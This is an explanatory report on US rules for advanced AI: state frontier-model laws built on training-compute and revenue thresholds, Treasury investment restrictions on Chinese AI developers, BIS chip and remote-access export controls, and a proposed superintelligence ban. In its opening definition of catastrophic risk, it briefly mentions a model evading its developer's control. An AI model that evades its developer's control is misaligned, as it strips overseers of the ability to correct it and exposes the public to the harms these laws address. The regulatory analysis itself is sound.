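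## State frontier AI laws in the US, which turn on training compute and revenue

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. The laws apply to developers that train a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its intended use. Most of the duties apply only if the developer's annual revenue is also above $500 million.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to register from that date, but they do not have to publish safety frameworks or hire auditors until 2028. All three laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such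 as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

### From an executive order to three state laws

The 10²⁶ figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models". The main definition covered large general models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so, even if they had safeguards.

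A company could not easily tell whether its model fitted that description, so the order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied an interim test until it did. The interim test covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the best models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations or less, so no one yet knew what a model above the higher threshold could do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

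California's legislature had meanwhile used the same figure in the bill SB 1047. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test was meant to keep the law useful as training methods improved. But *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2024. Developers applying the second test would therefore have had no known model to compare theirs with.

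After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced the performance test with a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to both take more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. The change exempted cheap models that used a lot of compute, but it also removed the test meant to cover capable models that used little.

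On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that training run would cost about $139 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold, so the bill would have covered the model. At $1 an hour, the same run would produce an equally capable model for about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered it. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

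Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In a passage of the veto message that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he described a choice between "the cost and number of computations" and "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which dropped SB 1047's training-cost threshold but kept a compute threshold. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so covering a harmless model by mistake does less damage than it would under a stricter law.

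New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and kept the $100 million cost floor. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Suppose a company used the outputs of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a smaller one with 2 × 10²⁵. At $2 a chip-hour, the second training run would cost about $28 million, so the bill would have covered the smaller model too.

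Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but had already agreed with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced most of the text with California's wording and removed the cost floor, the distillation clause and a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

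| Version | Compute test | What it added | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Over 10²⁶, or over 10²³ for mainly biological data | First US threshold | |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10²⁶ | Alternative test of expected performance | Biological threshold |
| SB 1047, final version | Over 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Cost floor; fine-tunes of covered models above 3 × 10²⁵ and $10 million | Performance test |
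| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Distilled models above $5 million | SB 1047's separate rule on fine-tunes |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Over 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | $500 million revenue tier; compute a developer "intends to use" | Cost floor |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | California's revenue tier and intent wording | Cost floor; distilled models |
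| SB 315, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Annual independent audits | The words "intends to use" |

### Intent to use a quantity of compute

The total compute used in a training run cannot be measured until the run is finished. A legislature that wants a safety plan in place before then has to base the duty on something else, most obviously the developer's plans. These laws therefore include a limited intent test, based on how much compute the developer intends to use, regardless of the model's purpose.

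Executive Order 14110 applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. Hardly any finished model can have met the general threshold during the order's fifteen months, so the order applied mainly through this phrase, to companies that were training such a model or planning to. The word "demonstrating" suggests that a company would have had to show its intent outwardly, for instance by reserving the chips.

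SB 53 starts to apply slightly later. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that intends to pass the threshold is therefore covered from the first day of training, but not while it has only reserved the chips. With 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations lasts about 87 days and passes the 10²⁶ threshold on about day 29. If the law counted only compute already used, the developer could train for four weeks before it had any duties.

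An earlier New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act would have required anyone who "sets out to train" a model that would make them a large developer "if completed as planned" to write a safety protocol and send the state a copy before training. Legislators deleted that duty, and the version they passed required nothing until a developer was about to deploy its model. The amended Act (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's phrase "intends to use". It also prohibits a large frontier developer from developing a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. A company training its first such model becomes a frontier developer only when training begins, so it needs to have the statement ready that day.

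The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which state senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 11, copied the phrase "has used, or intends to use". The final *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dropped it and covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with enough compute to pass the threshold. The new wording may make little difference. If a court required the developer to have already used 10²⁶ operations, "initiates" would add nothing to "trains". The better reading is that the law applies from the first day of a run planned to pass the threshold, so a court would still have to look at the developer's plan.

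The deletion may matter more for companies that modify other people's models. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. All three laws count the original training run towards a model's total compute, so the result may well be a frontier model. In California, the start-up can argue that it did not use that much compute itself. That argument is harder in Illinois, where the law does not clearly require the developer to have used all the compute itself.

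Under an intermediate Illinois draft, someone who modified another developer's model counted as a frontier developer only if they met the definition for the modified version, and the original developer was not responsible for that version. A further *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* deleted those sentences on May 21. A court would probably still exempt the start-up, because treating a small fine-tuning run as frontier development would be strange, but the text no longer makes this clear.

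Intent to use a given amount of compute is much easier to prove than the aims that matter under the Texas Act. A developer has to choose the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, and anyone who sees those figures can estimate the compute by multiplying them together and then by six. If a company says it planned to stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but its configuration files specify a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, its claim is inconsistent with the files, which imply about 3 × 10²⁶. Budgets and chip contracts are also useful evidence.

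The difficult case is a developer that really plans to stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations but continues because the model keeps improving. In California, it becomes a frontier developer when it decides to continue. An investigator may struggle to date that decision, but it cannot be later than the day the run passes the threshold.

### Revenue and the second tier

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models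 internally.

A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This is the easiest trigger in these laws to check, because the figure is in the company's accounts before training starts. It also spares small companies, which was one of the California legislature's stated aims.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much a company can spend on training. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and have no revenue. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a framework. A parent company's revenue would count, but a non-controlling investor's would not, because that investor would not be an affiliate. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 would have covered this start-up fully, because it classed a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on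 compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the change to a revenue test narrowed the group of developers with additional duties.

In New York the start-up would also face little risk of a penalty for ignoring its remaining duties, because the amended Act's main penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers. Penalties under that clause are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 text.

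### The case for a compute threshold

Researchers have found that models usually improve fairly predictably as developers increase compute, data and parameters. These regularities, called scaling laws, are the reason for treating compute as a sign of capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as difficult to manipulate and more closely correlated with performance than the other technical inputs a law could use.

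By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's frontier AI law. It has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is harder to verify than revenue because regulators still depend mostly on the developer's own figure.

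Pistillo and Villalobos defend compute thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". On their account, the threshold selects models for closer attention and does not establish that they are dangerous. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer loses some time on tests and paperwork. That is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but dangerous models below the threshold still get no closer attention. The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission can designate a model below its 10²⁵ presumption. None of the three state laws gives an official that power.

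The number of models a law covers depends heavily on where it sets the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶. Both numbers must be higher now, after two more years of larger training runs. Exact counts are difficult because leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

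### Better models from less training compute

A compute threshold stays fixed while developers learn to do more with each operation. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, developers could match a 2024 model that took 10²⁶ operations with a 2026 model that took 2.5 × 10²⁵, and none of the state laws would cover the 2026 model.

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that reduce training compute and propose a fix for each. They wrote about Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act, before SB 53 existed.

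| Technique | Why a threshold may miss it | Proposed repair | Treatment in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The order did not make clear whether it counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | Counts all of it |
| Reusing one model to train another, as in distillation | The new model benefits from work that its own total leaves out | Allow for a saving of up to ten times | No adjustment |
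| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | The result can match a model that would have needed more compute | Count this compute and allow for a saving of 20% to 76% | Probably counts both stages, without adjustment |
| Using more compute to answer each question | The threshold counts only training | Take this compute into account | Does not count it |

California has therefore closed the first gap more firmly than Pistillo and Villalobos suggested. The second gap is still open in all three states, now that New York has deleted its distillation clause. That clause would have closed only part of the gap, since it covered only distillation from frontier models, and developers can also distill from a model just below the threshold.

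The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. Inference is the computing a model does when somebody uses it. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually lets a developer reach the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. Each answer then costs far more, which limits the technique for a mass-market chatbot but matters less to somebody who needs a single answer to a dangerous question.

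If a law counted inference compute, the same model could be covered when one customer ran it for an hour per question but not when another ran it for a second. Regulators could avoid this by counting the most inference compute that the developer offers or uses in testing. This would not work for open-weight models, because the developer does not control how long other people run them.

The proposed repairs would also weaken one of the best arguments for compute, that the number is hard to dispute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and some help from an older model. A tenfold adjustment raises the total to 2 × 10²⁶, so the law applies. The developer will reply that its saving was only threefold, and it may be right. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

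A more basic objection is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies easily stop serving their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. A developer that wants to avoid SB 53 could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and its model would be almost as capable as one just over the threshold.

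### The supercomputer limits and the problem of updating

Ordinary computers kept passing the limits that the US set on supercomputer exports in the 1990s, so the Clinton administration had to raise them repeatedly to avoid damaging the American computer industry. The unit used to set them, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), later became obsolete, and according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

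As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more and more ordinary models exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An official with the power to change that number can fix this by raising it. But no training compute threshold, high or low, will capture abilities that come from distillation or inference. Covering those abilities requires a different measure, and choosing one is harder than revising a number.

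The state laws are badly prepared for changes in developers' methods. The final SB 1047 would have let an agency set new compute figures, and Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to update the order's conditions regularly. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the threshold, and the legislature must pass a new law to make them. Officials in New York and Illinois will likewise recommend updates in annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029. There is an argument for leaving the decision to elected legislators, but developers could easily have changed their methods again by the time an amendment passes.

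Letting an agency set the number does not guarantee speed either. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments and wait before a new rule applies, a process that can take several months to several years. Congress can shorten the process or let the agency skip parts of it.

### Company size and capability as alternatives

One alternative is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this "entity-based" approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. A law could, for example, cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development.

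This would avoid several of the problems above. A company that has already spent the money would be covered before its next training run, so the law would not need to refer to the company's intent. The company could not escape its duties by distilling a large model into a small one, because they would not depend on the size of any single model. Some safety measures also naturally apply to a whole company, such as protecting its models from theft or controlling how its staff use unfinished ones.

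The main objection to a spending test is that it would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It would also be slow to reach a new company that is spending fast but has not yet passed the limit. Companies would argue about which salaries, chips and data centres count as AI development. There are disputes about how to count training compute too, but everyone is at least counting the same kind of thing.

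SB 53 applies a compute threshold to the model and a revenue threshold to the company. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, puts more emphasis on the company. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. The bill keeps 10²⁶ operations as the basic threshold. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* defines a large developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on AI development.

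A third tier would also require ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body for developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would qualify. The start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales would still not count as large, no matter how much it spent.

The other alternative is to define covered models by what they can do, with a standard that adjusts over time. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 compared new models with a fixed point, the performance of a 10²⁶-operation model in 2024. This keeps dangerous models covered as methods improve, but it also covers every cheap model that eventually reaches the same level. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones of the day. That keeps the group small, although a model that was dangerous enough to regulate last year may drop out just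 because others have overtaken it. Under either version, the developer would have only a forecast of a model's capabilities before training, probably based largely on compute.

The courts are another obstacle to a federal law of this kind. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites a 2011 case in which manufacturers complained that an Energy Department rule stretched the term "small electric motor" to cover motors of up to three horsepower. The court accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable, but today the judges would decide for themselves which reading was best. If Congress enacted a phrase like "similar or greater performance" and an agency translated it into a new compute figure, a developer could challenge that figure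 in the same way. Congress could largely prevent this by expressly authorising the agency to set the number.

### SB 53 applied to the Firm, the Team and the Lab

The Firm becomes a frontier developer on the first day of its training run, because it intends to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its revenue of $2 billion also makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, even though it says it is only looking for medicines. That aim will appear under "intended uses" in the report it publishes on release, but has no other effect on its duties. The Firm could argue that its model falls outside the definition of a foundation model because it is not "designed for generality of output", but that argument would be weak for a general-purpose model.

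Keeping the model in-house would help the Firm less than it might in the EU. The Firm would not have to publish a release report, but its framework would still have to cover internal use, and it would have to send the state regular summaries of the risks.

The Firm's position is less certain under the federal bill. Its training run costs a little over $400 million at $2 a chip-hour, so it would count as large only if it spent nearly $600 million more on AI development within three years.

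SB 53 does not apply to the Team, whose fine-tuning takes 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. If the open-weight model it started from took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the modified version might count as a frontier model, but the Team itself has not used nearly that much compute. Even if the Team were covered, the law concerns mass casualties and very large property losses, not sexual images of real people.

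The law does not cover the Lab either. Its model used 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold, and is probably not a foundation model, because it was trained mainly on biological sequences, which are not broad data. Executive Order 14110's biological threshold would have covered the model, although a university might have argued that it was not one of the "companies" that had to report. None of the three states adopted that threshold, even though their definitions of catastrophic risk list help with biological weapons among the first harms. California's legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it might then need to pass another law.

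## US investment and export controls, which test intended use and compute together

Two US federal programmes aim to slow China's development of military AI through rules that depend on intended use and computing power. The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2, 2025, restricts US investment in Chinese AI developers. The Commerce Department's export controls restrict access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies do not need US permission to train models, so the duties fall mainly on investors, chip sellers and data centre operators, who have to find out what the companies they fund or supply are doing.

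### What the investment rule covers

President Biden ordered the investment programme in August 2023. It covers semiconductors and quantum technology as well as AI, and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is the only "country of concern". The order mainly targets the management help, business contacts and prestige that American investors bring, because Chinese companies can raise money elsewhere. The rule therefore covers deals such as buying shares in a private company or forming a joint venture, but generally not buying publicly traded shares.

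The text, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), prohibits some deals and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completion. For AI, the type of deal depends on what the Chinese company develops:

| Trigger | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | System designed exclusively for such a use, or the developer intends such a use | System designed for such a use, but not exclusively |
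| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (simulated break-ins) or control of robots | | The developer intends such a use |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²³ operations |
| Training compute, with mainly biological sequence data | Over 10²⁴ operations | Over 10²³ operations |
| Developer is on certain US sanctions, export-control or military lists | Any activity in this table | |

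Military use does not have to be the developer's only intended use. Suppose a company builds route-planning software for supermarkets and also plans to sell it to the army. The rule's examples of military use include combat logistics, so it prohibits an American investment even if the army would be a minor customer. Under the Texas Act's "sole intent" wording, the supermarket business would be a defence.

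"Designed" seems to refer more to a system's features. The rule's examples of design for surveillance include image recognition and location tracking. If a company sells shopping centres camera software that can follow one face across a city, the Treasury could argue that the software is also designed for mass surveillance. An investment in the company would then be notifiable even if the company had no surveillance customers in mind.

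A company can also "develop" a system by substantively modifying someone else's. The Treasury counts removing a model's safeguards as a substantive modification, but not routine maintenance. A company that fine-tunes a model only for its own internal, non-commercial use is generally outside the rule, unless that use is military, surveillance or one of a few others the rule lists.

The rule is stricter for a company that sells its fine-tuned model. Suppose the company starts with an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and adds only 10²¹ of its own. The rule covers anyone who develops a system "trained using" more than 10²⁵ operations, and does not specify who must have done the training. On a literal reading, it bars Americans from investing in this company.

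### Why the Treasury kept both tests

Some commenters asked the U.S. Department of the Treasury to drop the end-use tests for notifiable AI deals and rely on compute alone. Investors would then not have had to judge a developer's plans. The Treasury refused, reasoning that a system can matter to national security because of its use or its sophistication. It published this explanation with the rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024).

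A model that picks out tanks in drone footage might take 10²¹ operations to train, a hundredth of the lower compute threshold, so only the end-use test covers it. A general chatbot trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has no listed use and is covered only by the compute test. Its developer may sincerely want to sell it to offices, but the Chinese army could use it too.

Another commenter wanted to return to an earlier outline, which made a deal notifiable only if the system was designed exclusively for certain uses. The Treasury considered this too narrow for technology with both civilian and military uses. A developer could have kept a deal from being notifiable by adding one harmless function to the system. The final rule keeps "exclusively" in the prohibition on systems designed for military use, but the prohibition also applies if the developer intends the system for military use, which covers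 most of the systems that "exclusively" would leave out.

The Treasury also rejected a request to protect investment in fields such as healthcare, education and farming. It argued that any system above the compute threshold or with a listed use could, by its nature, help develop military or surveillance capabilities. This is plausible for a large general model that a hospital happens to use, but less convincing for a small Chinese company that makes an AI spam filter. The filter is probably a "cybersecurity application", which would make an investment in the company notifiable however small the system is. This overinclusion only requires the investor to file one form, and the investment can still go ahead.

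According to LexBlog, the Treasury chose the lowest compute threshold it had proposed for notification. The Treasury's thresholds have the same general weaknesses as those in the state laws, such as missing distilled models. But the Treasury has to reassess them periodically and can change them by public notice, whereas California's legislature has to pass a new law to change its own.

### What an investor has to find out

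An American investor usually cannot read a Chinese developer's internal messages, and neither can the Treasury. The rule therefore depends on what the investor knew when the deal was made, and it defines knowledge broadly. An investor knows a fact if it:

- actually knows that the fact exists or is substantially certain to occur
- is aware of a high probability that the fact exists or will occur
- has "reason to know" that the fact exists.

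The first two are close to knowledge under the Model Penal Code. "Reason to know" is closer to negligence, because it can cover an investor who never thought about the question. The Treasury considers what the investor knew or could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", including what questions the investor asked, what contractual assurances it sought, what public and private information it gathered, and which databases it searched. The Treasury also considers warning signs, such as evasive answers, and whether the investor deliberately avoided learning the truth.

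Suppose an American fund wants to buy a fifth of a Chinese start-up that makes vision software for drones. The founders tell the fund that all their customers are farmers, but refuse to put this in the contract. A public procurement database lists the start-up as a supplier to the Chinese army. If the fund invests without searching the database, or after finding the entry, it probably has reason to know that the start-up intends a military use.

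The start-up's intent still matters, because the fund cannot have had reason to know of an intent that did not exist. If the army had bought the software for a non-military use, such as managing its vegetable gardens, the fund might have a defence. But the Treasury can build most of its case from the fund's own files and public records, without the founders admitting what they intended.

The fund must make the same inquiry about compute. Suppose a developer tells the fund that it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the deal is only notifiable. But if the developer's published technical report lists 30 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ and the rule prohibits the deal. The fund has to notice the discrepancy and ask about it.

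Investors objected to this uncertainty because due diligence in China can be difficult and the target holds much of the information. Several asked for a safe harbour, which would guarantee protection to anyone who took specified steps, such as obtaining written assurances. The U.S. Department of the Treasury declined because every deal is different, but it added a clause committing it to consider all the relevant circumstances. It also suggested that investors who cannot verify a fact, and see no warning signs, may want to get assurances in the contract. A safe harbour would have been more predictable, but it could also have reduced the inquiry to getting the target's lawyers to sign a standard form.

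The Treasury also refused to publish a list of the companies covered. A list would miss start-ups officials had never heard of, investors might stop checking companies that were not on it, and listed companies could restructure to escape the rule. The Treasury added that investors in early-stage companies often know more about them than the government does. The rule does use existing US government lists to prohibit some deals that would otherwise be notifiable, but those lists do not include every covered company.

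For some deals, the investor's own purpose is enough to trigger the rules. An American company that buys land in China and plans to build an AI laboratory there can be covered even if the laboratory never opens. The Treasury intends to judge such plans by "objective indicators", including business plans, presentations to investors and correspondence with the Chinese government.

If an investor learns after a deal of a fact that would have brought the deal under the rule, it must notify the Treasury within 30 days. Even if it does, the Treasury can still find that it had reason to know earlier. But an investor does not have to sell its shares merely because the company changes its business after a lawful deal.

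### The 2025 statute

Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the Act did not immediately change the Treasury's regulations, so the AI tests and compute thresholds above still apply. According to Steptoe, the Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to issue new regulations.

The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern. It also adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the covered technologies, but leaves the technical details to the Treasury (Covington, 2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Act widens the definition of covered companies to include those under the "direction or control" of certain Chinese entities or political leaders. This gives ownership and political ties more weight,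 though the company's activities still matter.

The investor's state of mind will also matter, because the Act refers to "knowingly" engaging in covered transactions (Arnold & Porter, 2025). The Act lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it (Military.com, *COINS Act*, 2026).

### Chips for a prohibited use

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. Many of its licence requirements depend on the chip and its destination country. An end-use control depends instead on what the exporter knows about how someone will use the chip, and can apply to sales that would otherwise need no licence.

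The export rules define knowledge in much the same way as the investment rule, which borrowed from them. BIS also publishes "red flags", such as a customer who won't explain what a product is for. An exporter who sees one is supposed to investigate before shipping and cannot avoid knowledge by ignoring it. A December 2024 rule added eight red flags, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

In May 2025, BIS applied this system to AI training. It warned that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the company knows that the operator will use them to train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Separate guidance listed red flags for chip sales, including a data centre operator that cannot confirm it has enough electricity and cooling to run the chips ordered.

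That red flag helps an exporter detect chips that are being diverted, but not the purpose of a model trained on them. An American company might sell chips to a Malaysian data centre that rents them to a Chinese company, which uses them to train a general chatbot. If the Chinese army used the chatbot two years later to analyse intercepted messages, the exporter would have had to predict a use that the developer may not have planned. The May 2025 control works better when the customer is a weapons laboratory.

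### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The ordinary chip controls applied to shipments, so they also did not cover rented computing power. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

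The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to entities headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to entities whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order.

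"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000, so about 750 of these chips would reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would take about four days to train a model past the Treasury's notification threshold of 10²³ operations, and more than a year to reach 10²⁵.

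Whether the rule applies depends mainly on ownership and computing power. BIS calls it an end-use control, but the licence requirement is the same whether the Chinese customer's project is military or civilian. Unlike thresholds for training compute, the rule also covers chips that customers use to run finished models.

Purpose matters mostly as grounds for an exception. BIS does not require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because it does not think they pose the same threat. This spares ordinary businesses from applying for a licence, but it also gives customers a reason to describe their work as recommendation. A data centre that rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese retailer may find it hard to tell whether the retailer is using some of them to train a language model.

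The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single unit. An operator cannot stay below it just by splitting a connected cluster between two buildings. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, though training one large model across them would be much harder. The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

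Chip sellers and data centres still have to investigate, but they now check who owns the customer and how much capacity it rents. Data centre operators have their own records of capacity. Shell companies can obscure ownership, but company registers and contracts usually provide more evidence of who owns a customer than a general-purpose model provides of its future military use.

### Evidence of evasion

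Chinese companies have used both remote access and foreign subsidiaries to get around restrictions on shipping chips to China. Shortly before the new rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was meant to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the aim as preventing circumvention. But much of this activity may have been lawful under the 2009 advice, and Morrison Foerster thinks some of the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable.

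Whether a company needs a licence to buy advanced AI chips through a foreign subsidiary depends on the location of its headquarters or ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance dated May 31, 2026, and told reporters that the requirements had been in place since 2023. In May 2025 the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports questions about whether Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia then bought advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries without the necessary licences. A trigger based on ownership has little effect if sellers misunderstand it or do not check who owns the buyer.

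The November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". There is an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The quoted phrase is BIS's judgment of the risk and doesn't show how many chips have been smuggled. But since January 2026, BIS has made some direct sales to China easier by considering licences case by case for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200.

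### The investment rule applied to the Firm and the Lab

Suppose that the Firm and the Lab were Chinese.

The Firm's general-purpose model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 30 times the threshold for a prohibited deal. An American fund that knows this, or has reason to know it, may not buy shares in the Firm while it is private. The Firm's aim of medical discovery makes no difference, because the Treasury refused to exempt healthcare. The fund could request a national interest exemption, but the Treasury expects to grant these only in exceptional circumstances.

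The answer is less certain if the fund invests a year before the training run. The fund could argue that the Firm has not yet developed a system "trained using" that much compute. The Treasury could reply that the rule's definition of "develop" includes design, so the Firm is covered once it starts designing the model. That reply would be strong if the Firm had told investors the planned size. If the Firm had no such plan at the time, the fund could keep its shares after training began, but generally could not buy more in the next funding round.

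Training the Lab's vaccine model took 2 × 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequences. This is below the EU and state thresholds but twice the investment rule's threshold for biological models. If the university turned the Lab into a company, the rule would prohibit an American drug maker from buying a stake, even if the Lab's aims were good. The drug maker could still give the Lab a research grant that brought no ownership or similar rights, because the rule covers investments and not scientific cooperation by itself.

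The rule does not define "primarily". If 45% of the training data were biological sequences and the rest were scientific papers, the Lab could argue that the general threshold applied. The drug maker could then invest and notify the Treasury, although the model might be just as useful for making a virus more dangerous.

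## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which turns on capability

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses human reasoning. The ban would depend on what a system can do, unlike the investment rule, which depends on what a Chinese company intends and how much compute it uses.

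The sponsors announced the bill with a short summary on September 3 and released the full text on September 23. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Unless it passes before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

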